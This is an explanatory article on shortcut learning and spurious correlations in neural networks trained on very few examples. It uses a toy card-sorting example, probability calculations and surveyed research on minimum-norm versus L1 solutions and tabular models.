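# Shortcut learning in neural networks trained on very few examples

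## Fitting a network to a handful of examples

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from roughly one to a few dozen labelled examples. Neural networks, the models behind most current artificial intelligence, can nearly always reproduce the labels of so few examples, but their answers on new ones are much less reliable. Many different rules fit the training examples but give different answers on new ones, and the rule a network learns often relies on properties of the input that are unrelated to the task. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

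### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers into another. For a picture, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights and adds the products to get several sums. It applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the operation with different weights. The last layer produces a score. If the task is to sort pictures into A and B, a positive score can stand for A and a negative score for B.

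Training sets the network's weights, usually starting from random values that produce useless scores. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels; it is zero for a perfect match and grows with the errors. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its slope, recalculates the slopes, and repeats. Each step replaces a weight *w* by *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η*, the learning rate, scales the step. The person who sets the task supplies examples and labels but no rule such as "triangles are A", and gradient descent adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss.

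A network fits its examples perfectly when it labels all of them correctly. With few examples this is easy, because a network typically has thousands or millions of weights, far more than a handful of labels can determine. Such a network is over-parametrised, meaning it can fit the same examples perfectly in many different ways. Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training finds.

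An exact fit is therefore weak evidence that a network will do well on new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but inevitably failed on new images. When trained with the true labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones.

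### Eight cards

Suppose someone draws one figure on each of eight cards, varying the shape, colour, size and position. They then label the cards by a short rule: triangles are A, and everything else is B.

| Card | Shape | Colour | Size | Position | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | red | large | left | A |
| 2 | triangle | red | large | right | A |
| 3 | triangle | red | small | left | A |
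| 4 | triangle | blue | large | left | A |
| 5 | circle | red | small | right | B |
| 6 | square | blue | large | right | B |
| 7 | circle | blue | small | left | B |
| 8 | square | blue | small | right | B |

Shape is the only single property that sorts all eight cards correctly. The rules "red is A", "large is A" and "left is A" are each right on only six cards. But the rule "a card is A if it has at least two of the properties red, large and left" also labels every card correctly. So does a points system that gives two points for a triangle and one point each for red, large and left, and labels a card A if it scores three or more.

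A ninth card shows a small blue triangle on the right. It is A by the card-maker's criterion. It is B under the two-out-of-three rule, because it has none of the three properties, and also under the points system, because it scores only two points.

If circles and squares count together as non-triangles, there are sixteen possible kinds of card. The table fixes the labels of eight kinds and leaves the other eight free, so 2⁸ = 256 rules for labelling all sixteen kinds agree with the table, including the card-maker's criterion. The two-out-of-three rule is the worst of these, because it mislabels all eight kinds outside the table. The points system mislabels only two of them, the small blue triangle on the right and the large red non-triangle on the left.

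Gradient descent can reach the points system in a single step, using a very small network with one weight for each property. Each property is coded as +1 or −1 (triangle or not, red or blue, large or small, left or right), and the label is +1 for A and −1 for B. The score is the weighted sum of the four properties, and the loss is half the average squared difference between score and label. If all the weights start at zero, the initial slope of the loss for each weight is minus the average of property times label over the eight cards. For shape that average is 1, because shape and label agree on every card. For colour, size and position it is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, because each agrees with the label on six cards and disagrees on two. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step sets the shape weight to 0.2 and the other three to 0.1.

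All eight scores now have the correct sign. The ninth card scores 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.1, which means B. Further steps change the relative sizes of the four weights by an amount that depends on the loss and the network's design. This toy example is also easier than a real case, because a real network receives pixels and has no input that stands for "triangle".

### Shortcuts and the rule someone intended

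Definitions of shortcuts usually start from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes them as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the figures to other corners, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the figures were and ignored their shape. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper by the same researchers in The Gradient, says that location and shape were both valid solutions to the training task, so there was no reason to expect the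 network to use shape.

The intended rule is the decision rule that the person who set the task had in mind. A core feature is a property of the input that the intended rule depends on, which for the cards is shape. An irrelevant feature is one the rule does not depend on, such as colour. A spurious correlation is a match in the training data between an irrelevant feature and the label. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that works on the training data and similar data but fails when a spurious correlation is broken.

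Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what someone intends the network to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Someone who wants to sort the birds by anatomy will call the background spurious, while someone who wants to sort them by habitat will call the background relevant and the anatomy spurious, even though the photographs and labels are the same. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang found that few machine-learning papers apply that test. Researchers ask instead whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether relying on it does harm. For the cards, the test that matters is relevance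 to the task, which the card-maker decides.

Small training sets raise a difficulty that the 2020 definition does not quite cover. The stars and moons had a systematic correlation that came from the way the data were collected, so more pictures of the same kind would have preserved it. If the card-maker chose colours, sizes and positions by tossing a coin, the matches in the table are chance correlations, which arise only because the sample is small and fade as more cards are added. Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" for rules that fit the training examples but fail on new examples drawn in the same way, and reserve "shortcut" for rules that pass that test but fail a harder one. Steinmann and colleagues also exclude chance correlations, by assuming in their formal definition that drawing the sample adds no errors of its own. Other researchers include them. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024),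 in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation, and Bell and Wang give the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears in a new sample.

If the triangles in a set of eight training cards are red only by chance, more cards from the same maker will fix the problem, but they won't if the maker habitually draws triangles in red. Nobody can tell which is the case from the eight cards alone, and gradient descent performs the same calculations either way, so it is reasonable to use "shortcut" for both when there are few examples.

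The literature has several other names for much the same thing as shortcut learning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities pursue one goal under different terms and mostly cite their own members. "Clever Hans behaviour" is named after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to its questioners' faces. Some authors use "confounder" for an irrelevant feature that a network relies on. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this because, in the study of causes, a confounder is a common cause that makes two of its effects correlate.

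### Three settings called few-shot

Researchers use "few-shot" for three different procedures. In one, a network starts from random weights and trains only on the few examples. Barak and Loewenstein (2022), in *Naive Few-Shot Learning*, did this with sequences of five images. They called it an unusual use of deep networks, since most researchers consider earlier training crucial even when the new task has few examples.

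Researchers more commonly start with a network pre-trained on a large collection of other data. A few labelled examples, called the support set, define the new task, and researchers test the result on new examples, called the query set. They can adapt the network to the support set by adjusting all of its weights or only those of the last layer. Some methods adjust no weights and instead compare each query with the support examples, using the numbers that the network's inner layers compute for them.

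The third procedure uses a language model, a network trained to predict how a text continues. The user writes a few labeled examples into the prompt, adds an unlabeled case, and lets the model continue the text. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect only the calculation for that prompt.

A network trained from random weights can get its rule from only two sources, the examples and the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. Pre-training adds a third source, the data the network was trained on earlier. Geirhos and colleagues report, for instance, that networks trained on standard photograph collections rely strongly on the texture of objects and largely ignore their overall shape. If such a network mislabelled the ninth card, the cause might be the eight cards or a million earlier photographs.

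Even in the pure case, the design of a network biases what it learns. The star-and-moon network was fully connected. Each unit in a layer of such a network has its own weight for every input, so the network applies different weights to a figure in a different corner. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights all over the picture, could not have taken the location shortcut.

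### The preference for simple functions

Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn functions that are simple in some specified sense, is the inductive bias discussed most often in this literature. Researchers have used it to explain why networks do well on new data when many functions that fit the training data perfectly would not. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a learner does not need a hard limit on the functions it can express, and explains much of the behaviour of over-parametrised networks through "soft" inductive biases instead.

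The same tendency can explain shortcuts. For *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a training set in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested networks on images where these cues indicated different labels. Three quite different kinds of network all relied on colour far more than on the other cues, even when training started from other random weights. The researchers attribute this to colour having the shortest description. They used far more than a handful of training images, but in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) expect the preference for simple cues to be strongest when data are scarce. They model a learner as minimising the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to encode the labels given that rule. Only the second part grows with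 the number of examples, so with few examples a short rule, such as the one about water in the bird photographs, gives the smallest total even if it predicts rather badly.

This works well where the irrelevant feature is the simpler one, as water is simpler than a bird's anatomy. With the eight cards, the relevant feature is simpler. "Triangles are A" mentions one property and makes no errors, while its rivals involve three or four properties and a count. If rules are ranked by length plus errors, the intended rule should easily come first. Yet irrelevant properties can still affect what a network learns. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) trained networks from random weights on puzzles in which exactly one property followed a rule. The output came to track the irrelevant properties too, though less strongly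 than the relevant one.

Part of the problem may be that "simple" need not mean the same thing for a network that receives pixels as for a person who sees a triangle. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and say they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to its success on new data. If they are right, a preference for simple functions does not guarantee that training will find the card-maker's criterion, even though no shorter rule in plain English fits the cards.

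## Coincidences in small samples

Colour, size and position each match the label on six of the eight cards, either by chance or because of the card-maker's habits. The probability of such chance matches depends on the number of cards and irrelevant features.

### What more data can cure

If the colour of each card is chosen by coin toss, it agrees with the label on half of all cards in the long run. In a sample of *n* cards, the share that agree typically differs from half by about 1/(2√*n*), which is 18 percentage points for eight cards and 1.8 points for 800. With eight cards, coin tosses produce at least six agreements or at least six disagreements 29% of the time. With 800 cards, they would practically never produce 600 agreements. But if the maker's habit makes colour agree with the label three times in four, the share stays near 75% as the sample grows. A larger sample therefore shows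 whether a correlation is systematic or due to chance.

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of systematic correlations. A world-induced correlation exists outside the data set. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time on water, so even a fair sample of bird photographs would contain that link. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how someone gathered the data. For instance, all the waterbird pictures, and no others, might carry a photographer's signature, and adding pictures from other photographers would break the link between signature and label. Despite its name, a sampling-induced correlation results from biased collection, not from chance in a small sample.

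### The chance of a perfect match

A few-shot learner has little data, so it matters how often chance produces a misleading feature. Suppose *n* examples are labeled A or B, and a fair coin decides whether each one is red or blue. The colors match the labels, with red for A and blue for B, with probability 1/2 on any one example and 2⁻ⁿ on all *n*. The reverse pairing is equally likely and just as misleading, so the chance of a perfect match in either direction is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

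The feature escapes a perfect match with probability 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ. If there are *d* such features, all independent, they all escape with probability (1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ)ᵈ. The chance that at least one matches perfectly is

1 − (1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ)ᵈ.

The chance is 2.3% for the three irrelevant properties of the eight cards. It rises quickly with the number of irrelevant features, and networks usually receive far more than three.

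| Labelled examples | 100 features | 10,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 2% | 85% |

The expected number of perfect matches is *d* × 2¹⁻ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is at most that number. Having *n* ≥ 1 + log₂(*d*/*δ*) examples is therefore enough to keep the chance at or below *δ*. For a 5% risk, that means 12 examples with 100 features, 19 with 10,000 and 26 with a million. The number of examples needed to rule out single-feature coincidences at a given risk grows with the logarithm of *d*, so doubling the number of features requires one more example.

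### Why the real risk differs

Real features differ from independent fair coins, and some of the differences lower the risk of a coincidental match. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have nearly the same brightness, so 10,000 pixels offer far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a match. Features that are usually present or usually absent also match balanced labels less often. A feature present in one picture in ten has only a 0.15% chance of perfectly separating three As from three Bs, compared with 3% for a fair coin.

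Graded features, such as brightness, raise the risk because a learner can draw the line between A and B at any value that separates the examples. With six As and six Bs, an unrelated graded feature puts the twelve examples in a random order. All the As are at one end in 2 of the 924 possible arrangements of the labels, a chance of 0.22%, which is more than four times the chance for a feature set by a fair coin. With 100 such graded features, the chance of at least one perfect separation is about 19%, compared with 5% for 100 coin-flip features.

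Imperfect matches can also do harm. In the toy network, gradient descent gave weight to colour although colour was right on only six cards. If one mistake in twelve is allowed, the chance that at least one of 100 coin-tossed features matches rises from 5% to 47%. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates the same problem with a simulation of 800 variables and only 60 observations, in which unrelated variables can show high correlations. If the variables are independent and normally distributed, the strongest of one variable's 799 correlations with the others is typically around 0.4, though all the true correlations are zero.

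Combinations of features make a much bigger difference. One such combination is whether two features have the same value, as when a card is either red and large or blue and small. If the features are independent fair coin flips, each such combination is also a fair coin flip, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs. With twelve examples, the expected number of perfect matches is 0.05 for the single features alone and about 2.5 once these pairs are included. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives how high a correlation the best weighted sum of a few features will reach with an outcome that is unrelated to any of the features. Researchers can use this as a baseline for judging whether a discovered correlation is higher than chance would produce. The baseline depends on the sample size, the number of features combined and the number available.

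If each rule can combine only a few features, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of *d*, multiplied by the number of features in a combination. Without that limit, it grows much faster. Four binary features define sixteen kinds of card, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules for labelling them. Each distinct example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so eight examples leave the 256 rules counted earlier. With a fifth binary feature, there are about 4.3 billion rules, and eight distinct examples leave nearly 17 million.

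Some of the rules that fit the training examples may not use the core feature. Ten irrelevant binary features, each set by a fair coin toss, have 1,024 possible combinations of values, so eight examples will all have different combinations about 97% of the time. When they do, a rule that lists each combination with its label classifies every training example correctly. The chance that at least one of the ten features predicts all eight labels by itself is under 8%. Many rules can therefore fit the examples by coincidence, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

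### Patterns that occur only once or twice

A feature may also be too rare to separate the examples by label, yet appear only in examples with the same label. If the only card with a coffee stain is an A, then every stained card in the sample is an A. Such coincidences are common. If 10,000 features each occur in 1% of examples, more than a thousand will typically occur exactly once in a sample of twelve.

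In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how few examples a network needs to pick up such a link. They used three standard image collections of handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They chose one class, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to between one and 5,000 of its training images (at most 1,000 for the photographs). The pattern was either a small mark or random noise spread over the whole picture. They trained five networks for each setting and calculated a "spurious score", the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the network's probability for the chosen class by more than 0.1.

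One to three marked images could be enough for a network to learn a shortcut. With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three marked images than with none, in all three collections and for both classes tested. Noise spread over the picture generally had more effect than a small mark.

The score is a sensitive measure because a probability can rise by 0.1 without changing the network's answer. When the researchers put the pattern on test images from other classes, accuracy on them started to drop noticeably at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

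The same researchers also tested natural backgrounds by removing one setting, such as autumn, from a collection of photographs and then restoring it for a single class of object. In five of nine trials, restoring ten photographs (less than 0.02% of the training images) was enough to make a pre-trained network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that class.

The effect varied a great deal in later experiments. In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) put a letter or a name on a single training image and tested whether the network's confidence rose when the same mark appeared on other images. The rise was statistically significant in 20% to 80% of training runs, depending on the image collection, but its average size was often tiny, at 0.03 for small colour photographs and 0.007 for chest X-rays.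 A mark is easier to learn when nothing else in the data varies in the same way. In a toy task where one input was zero for every training point but one, the networks memorised the exceptional value in 83% of runs, but in only 41% when the researchers added random variation to that input for the other points.

Which images have the pattern also matters. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) ranked images by difficulty, measured by a network's error on each image early in training, then drew a line through 100 images of one class (0.2% of the training set). When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the trained network almost completely ignored it. When it was on the 100 hardest, the network assigned nearly all test images of another class to the marked class if the line was added to them. Where the core feature was easy to recognise, the network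 relied on the line at first but stopped doing so later in training.

All of these image experiments used large training sets, so they do not measure the effect of one stained card among eight. The stain would be on one in eight examples rather than one in 60,000, and the other seven cards would give the network little practice in recognising triangles. If networks learn to use irrelevant patterns from hard examples, the risk is probably greater with eight cards, since nearly every card is hard for a network that has seen so few.

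### Hard cases for "irrelevant"

The discussion so far assumes that someone can tell irrelevant features from core ones. This is difficult when a feature always accompanies the core feature. For example, any straight-sided figure with three corners also has three sides. A rule about corners and a rule about sides therefore give the same answer for every straight-sided figure, and it makes no difference which one a network learns.

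A correlation between two things that share a cause can fail in new settings. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both depend on the phase of the moon. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious because brightness does not cause tides, but a model could still predict tides from brightness reasonably well. Its predictions would go wrong if someone measured the brightness under a street lamp.

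Researchers disagree about such cases because they define shortcuts differently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions in current use. Under the first, a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when conditions change. Under the second, it is a feature whose link with the label is not causal. Under the third, it is a feature that small deliberate changes to the input can overturn. Night brightness is a shortcut under the second definition, but not under the first as long as nobody lights a lamp.

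Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that has the same value for two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same label. By that definition, any feature that always varies with the label is also a core feature. Steinmann and colleagues argue instead that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because its strength has no bearing on whether the feature is relevant to the task. The disagreement is partly about which inputs matter, since relying on an irrelevant feature leads to errors only on inputs where the correlation does not hold.

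A definition of a shortcut can also be too broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists and a network's accuracy is above zero but below 100%, some feature is a shortcut relative to that core feature. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they count as a feature any function of the input with as many values as there are classes. The network's own answers can be such a function, so almost any pattern of mistakes qualifies as a shortcut.

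The other hard case is a task whose setter never said what was intended. For example, someone might find the eight labeled cards in a drawer and have no way to ask the person who made them. All 256 rules fit the cards, and nothing on the cards determines which rule was intended. "Triangles are A" is still a good guess, but only because people who label cards tend to use short rules. A network trained from random weights on the cards alone is trained without this knowledge about people.

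Bell and Wang note that in real tasks too, developers usually have only a loose idea of the function they want. They discuss a pneumonia-detection network that relied on a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Nobody had to state in advance that the token was irrelevant to the disease. But the card-maker may never have decided on an answer for a triangle with rounded corners, in which case there is no intended rule for the network to miss.

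### Examples chosen by a teacher

Someone who wants to convey a rule can choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. Two triangles that are both labelled A but differ in colour, size and position eliminate every rule based on one of those properties. Two such examples would do the same for 10,000 binary properties, whereas random draws need 19 examples to bring the risk of a coincidence below 5%. A triangle labelled A and a circle labelled B that are otherwise identical eliminate every rule that ignores shape, including all combinations of the other properties. The table of eight cards contains no such pair, which is why the cards did not eliminate the two-out-of-three rule.

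Choosing examples carefully eliminates the competing rules that a learner is most likely to consider, although any eight distinct cards still leave 256 rules open. It also avoids repetition, whereas eight random draws from the sixteen kinds of card produce only about 6.5 different kinds on average. But teachers can only vary the features they think of. If both triangles are on yellowed paper and the circle is on white, the paper color still matches the labels perfectly.

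The computer scientist Mikhail Bongard chose examples this way in a famous set of 100 visual puzzles. In each Bongard problem, six images on the left obey a rule and six on the right break it, often by following a contrasting rule. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, describe these puzzles as acts of communication. In a puzzle about figures nested inside other figures, Bongard varied the shapes and the number of objects to exclude narrower rules. In another, the rule is "a small figure is present", and one image contains only small figures. Without that image, a solver might conclude that a large figure must also be present.

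A solver who knows that someone chose the examples can learn from the choice. If no triangle appears in any of the twelve images, the rule is unlikely to be about triangles, because a teacher with such a rule would have shown one. Depeweg and colleagues built this reasoning into their program, which rejects any rule that mentions a kind of figure missing from the images. If the twelve images were random, the absence of triangles would be much weaker evidence.

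Even carefully chosen examples can fit more than one rule. In one of Bongard's problems, all the figures are circles. His answer is "outline circles on a straight line", but "outline figures on a straight line" fits equally well, and Depeweg and colleagues accept both.

Standard learning methods make no use of the teacher's intentions. Depeweg and colleagues gave simple measurements of the images, such as the position, area and perimeter of the figures, to a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of thresholds. On the puzzle about nested figures, the tree separated the twelve images perfectly by small, accidental differences in perimeter. The usual safeguard is to hold back some examples and test the learned rule on them, but this works poorly with only twelve images, where leaving one out can make the intended rule ambiguous. Ordinary network training doesn't use the teacher's intentions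 either. Bongard's images still exclude every rule they contradict, but the network receives only pixels and labels, with no indication that someone chose the images.

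## Why a network does not discard irrelevant inputs

On its first step, the toy network for the eight cards gives weight to colour, size and position as well as shape. If training continues with the same squared loss, those three weights shrink toward 0, because the only exact fit to the eight labels has weight 1 on shape and 0 on the rest. From the twelfth step on, the network labels the ninth card correctly. A larger network has many exact fits, and training usually reaches one that gives weight to irrelevant inputs.

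### One relevant input among a thousand

Suppose each example has one relevant input that equals its label, +1 or −1, and *d* irrelevant inputs, each set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. The network, like the one for the cards, scores an example by a weighted sum of its inputs. It trains on *n* examples, with *n* well below *d*, and fits them exactly if each score equals its example's label. The figures below use *n* = 20 and *d* = 1,000.

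One exact fit puts weight 1 on the relevant input and 0 on the others. The irrelevant inputs can also fit the labels on their own, because a thousand weights have to meet only twenty conditions. Infinitely many mixtures of these two solutions fit the labels too.

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the squared loss reaches the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each step adds a multiple of each training example's inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a weighted sum of those inputs. Any other exact fit equals this solution plus an extra part that increases the sum of squares without changing the training scores.

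Let *c* be the weight on the relevant input. It moves every training score by *c* towards the correct label, so the irrelevant inputs have to supply the remaining 1 − *c*. For a single example, they can do this with *d* small weights of size (1 − *c*)/*d*, each with the sign that moves the score towards the label. The squares of these weights add up to (1 − *c*)²/*d*. On the other examples the same weights meet unrelated coin tosses and nearly cancel out, so the network can treat all *n* examples this way with little interference. The total sum of squares is then approximately

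*c*² + *n*(1 − *c*)²/*d*.

Its slope is zero when *c* = *n*(1 − *c*)/*d*, which gives

*c* = *n*/(*n* + *d*).

With 20 examples and 1,000 irrelevant inputs, *c* is about 0.02, and the irrelevant inputs supply the other 98% of every training score. Spreading weight thinly across many inputs keeps the sum of the squared weights small. A thousand weights of 0.001 add up to 1, just as a single weight of 1 does, but their squares total 0.001 instead of 1.

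The solution favours the relevant input. Each input's weight is the number of examples where it agrees with the label minus the number where it disagrees, all divided by *n* + *d*. An irrelevant input that agrees on 12 of the 20 examples gets 4/1,020, or about 0.004. The relevant input gets 20/1,020, roughly four or five times the size of a typical irrelevant weight, but the thousand irrelevant inputs together can outweigh it.

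On a new example, the relevant input still moves the score by *n*/(*n* + *d*) in the right direction. The irrelevant inputs have fresh random signs, so their contributions add up to roughly normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation √(*nd*)/(*n* + *d*). Dividing the signal by the noise gives √(*n*/*d*). The share of new examples that the network labels correctly is therefore about

Φ(√(*n*/*d*)),

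where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For the example this is Φ(0.14), or 56%, which is barely better than guessing. To keep the accuracy constant as irrelevant inputs are added, *n* has to grow in proportion to *d*.

### Adding up absolute weights instead

The result changes if training minimises the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights. When any training example's score is multiplied by its label, each input contributes its weight times +1 or −1, which is at most the weight's absolute value. In an exact fit, these contributions add up to 1, so the absolute weights must add up to at least 1.

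They add up to exactly 1 only if every contribution reaches its maximum on every example. This requires each input with a non-zero weight to match the label on all *n* examples, or to be its opposite on all of them. An input that agrees on 19 of 20 examples gets no weight. Putting weight 1 on the relevant input reaches the minimum, and no other solution does unless an irrelevant input happens to match perfectly. By the coincidence formula given earlier, the probability of such a match is about 0.2% here, so the L1 solution has about a 99.8% chance of finding the single relevant input. When it does, it labels every new example correctly.

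With 1,000 irrelevant inputs, the two solutions compare as follows.

| Training examples | Accuracy of the minimum-norm solution | Chance that L1 uses only the relevant input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 14% |
| 20 | 56% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 61% | over 99.9% |

With ten examples, typically about two irrelevant inputs match the label in every example. The L1 penalty is then the same however the weight is divided among these inputs and the relevant one, so it does not favor the relevant input.

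### What carries over to networks

In a fully connected network of any depth, gradient descent changes each first-layer unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training examples, as in the linear case. An irrelevant input that happens to correlate with the needed change across those examples gets some weight. Nothing in the calculation pushes a weight towards zero because its input is irrelevant. Networks also start from random weights, and in the linear case any part of those weights that doesn't affect the training scores stays unchanged and adds more noise to the scores on new examples.

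Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which keeps falling as scores move further in the right direction. If a linear network can separate its examples, long training moves its weights towards a multiple of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the example with a thousand irrelevant inputs, these are almost always the minimum-norm weights derived above. With the eight cards, the change of loss makes the result worse. Starting from zero, the weights approach the ratio 3:1:1:1 for shape, colour, size and position, and the score of the ninth card stays below zero at every step. The network therefore never labels that card correctly, even though shape is one of only four inputs.

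The exact formulas do not carry over to networks with hidden layers, because these layers build new features during training and the result depends on how they are connected. Suppose each input is multiplied by its own two weights, *u* and then *v*, giving an overall weight of *uv*. The smallest value of *u*² + *v*² for a given product is 2|*uv*|, so minimising the sum of squared weights also minimises the L1 norm of the overall weights. In a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer and one output, however, minimising the sum of squared weights still leads to the minimum-norm solution.

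The success of L1 does not carry over directly to pictures either, because no single pixel equals the label. An L1 penalty on pixel weights favours rules that use few pixels, not necessarily rules about shape. The section on regularisation covers whether such penalties are useful in practice.

### Rotation invariance

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, traced the difference between penalizing squared weights and penalizing absolute weights to a symmetry. Rotating a set of examples replaces their inputs with certain mixtures of those inputs that preserve all distances between examples. With two inputs, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces *x*₁ and *x*₂ with (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2 and (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating all the training and test examples in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged.

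Minimising the sum of squared weights is rotation-invariant, because rotating the weights along with the inputs changes neither the scores nor the sum. Rotation can change the sum of absolute weights, called the L1 norm. For example, weights of 1 and 0 have an L1 norm of 1, but a 45-degree rotation makes both weights 0.71 and the norm 1.41. Minimising the L1 norm therefore favours rules that use few of the original inputs. A rotation-invariant learner treats each original input as one direction among infinitely many, so it has to find the relevant direction from the examples alone, and the number of directions to rule out grows with the number of inputs.

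Ng proved that for every rotation-invariant learner there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, yet the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the total number of inputs. Logistic regression (a linear classifier) with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. In Ng's experiment with 100 examples and one relevant input, the error stayed very low under the L1 penalty even with 1,000 inputs, but rapidly approached 50% under a penalty on squared weights as inputs were added.

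Ng lists multilayer networks trained by gradient descent as rotation-invariant learners, provided their starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent normal draws of equal variance. This covers fully connected networks but not convolutional ones, which use the arrangement of the pixels. Decision trees that test one input at a time are also not rotation-invariant.

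The worst-case lower bound guarantees that some problem with many irrelevant inputs is hard, but not that all such problems are. Difficulty also depends heavily on the scale of the inputs. If the relevant input in the linear example is ±3 instead of ±1, a smaller weight on it has the same effect, and the accuracy of the minimum-norm solution rises from 56% to about 90%. Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, had been proved to work well even with infinitely many inputs if that gap is wide. Ng pointed out that the gap must be wide relative to the spread of the data, which irrelevant inputs increase.

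### Useless columns in tables

Tables are a good way to test this theory because a column such as age or weight usually has its own meaning. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 tables, using up to 10,000 training rows in their main tests. The tree ensembles did better, and the researchers altered the tables to find out why.

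In one experiment, adding columns of random numbers widened the gap between fully connected networks and the other models, while removing the least informative columns narrowed it. In another, randomly rotating the tables hardly changed the fully connected network's performance, but the tree ensembles lost so much accuracy that the networks overtook them. Removing the less important half of the columns before rotating made the losses smaller, which links the effect of rotation to useless columns, as Ng's result would suggest. One of the networks, a transformer that first processes each column separately, was less affected by random columns than the fully connected network.

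These results describe networks trained from scratch on each table, but newer tabular networks learn from other tables first. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, trained a transformer on about nine million artificial tables. Given a new table, the network takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. This first version still lost accuracy when the researchers added useless columns, and rotation reduced its performance slightly. They attributed the weakness with useless columns to the artificial tables, which they had not designed to include many such columns.

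The second version of TabPFN, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), was no more vulnerable to added useless columns than the models it was compared with. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested it on artificial tables widened from 4 to 512 columns, only two of them informative, and its performance stayed high throughout. Another paper, also called *TabPFN* (2025), found that the network sometimes outperforms the lasso, a standard regression method with an L1 penalty, even when the lasso's assumptions hold.

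Hu and Ghelichi suggest that a network trained on many different tables gains nothing from memorising a random column's link with the label, because the link is meaningless in the next table. They call this a hypothesis, since nobody has retrained the network on other kinds of artificial table to test it. Their widest table had 1,500 training rows, nearly three per column, which is an easier case than 20 examples with 1,000 inputs. Still, the results show that sensitivity to useless columns is not a fixed property of neural networks.

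### Memorising fewer examples

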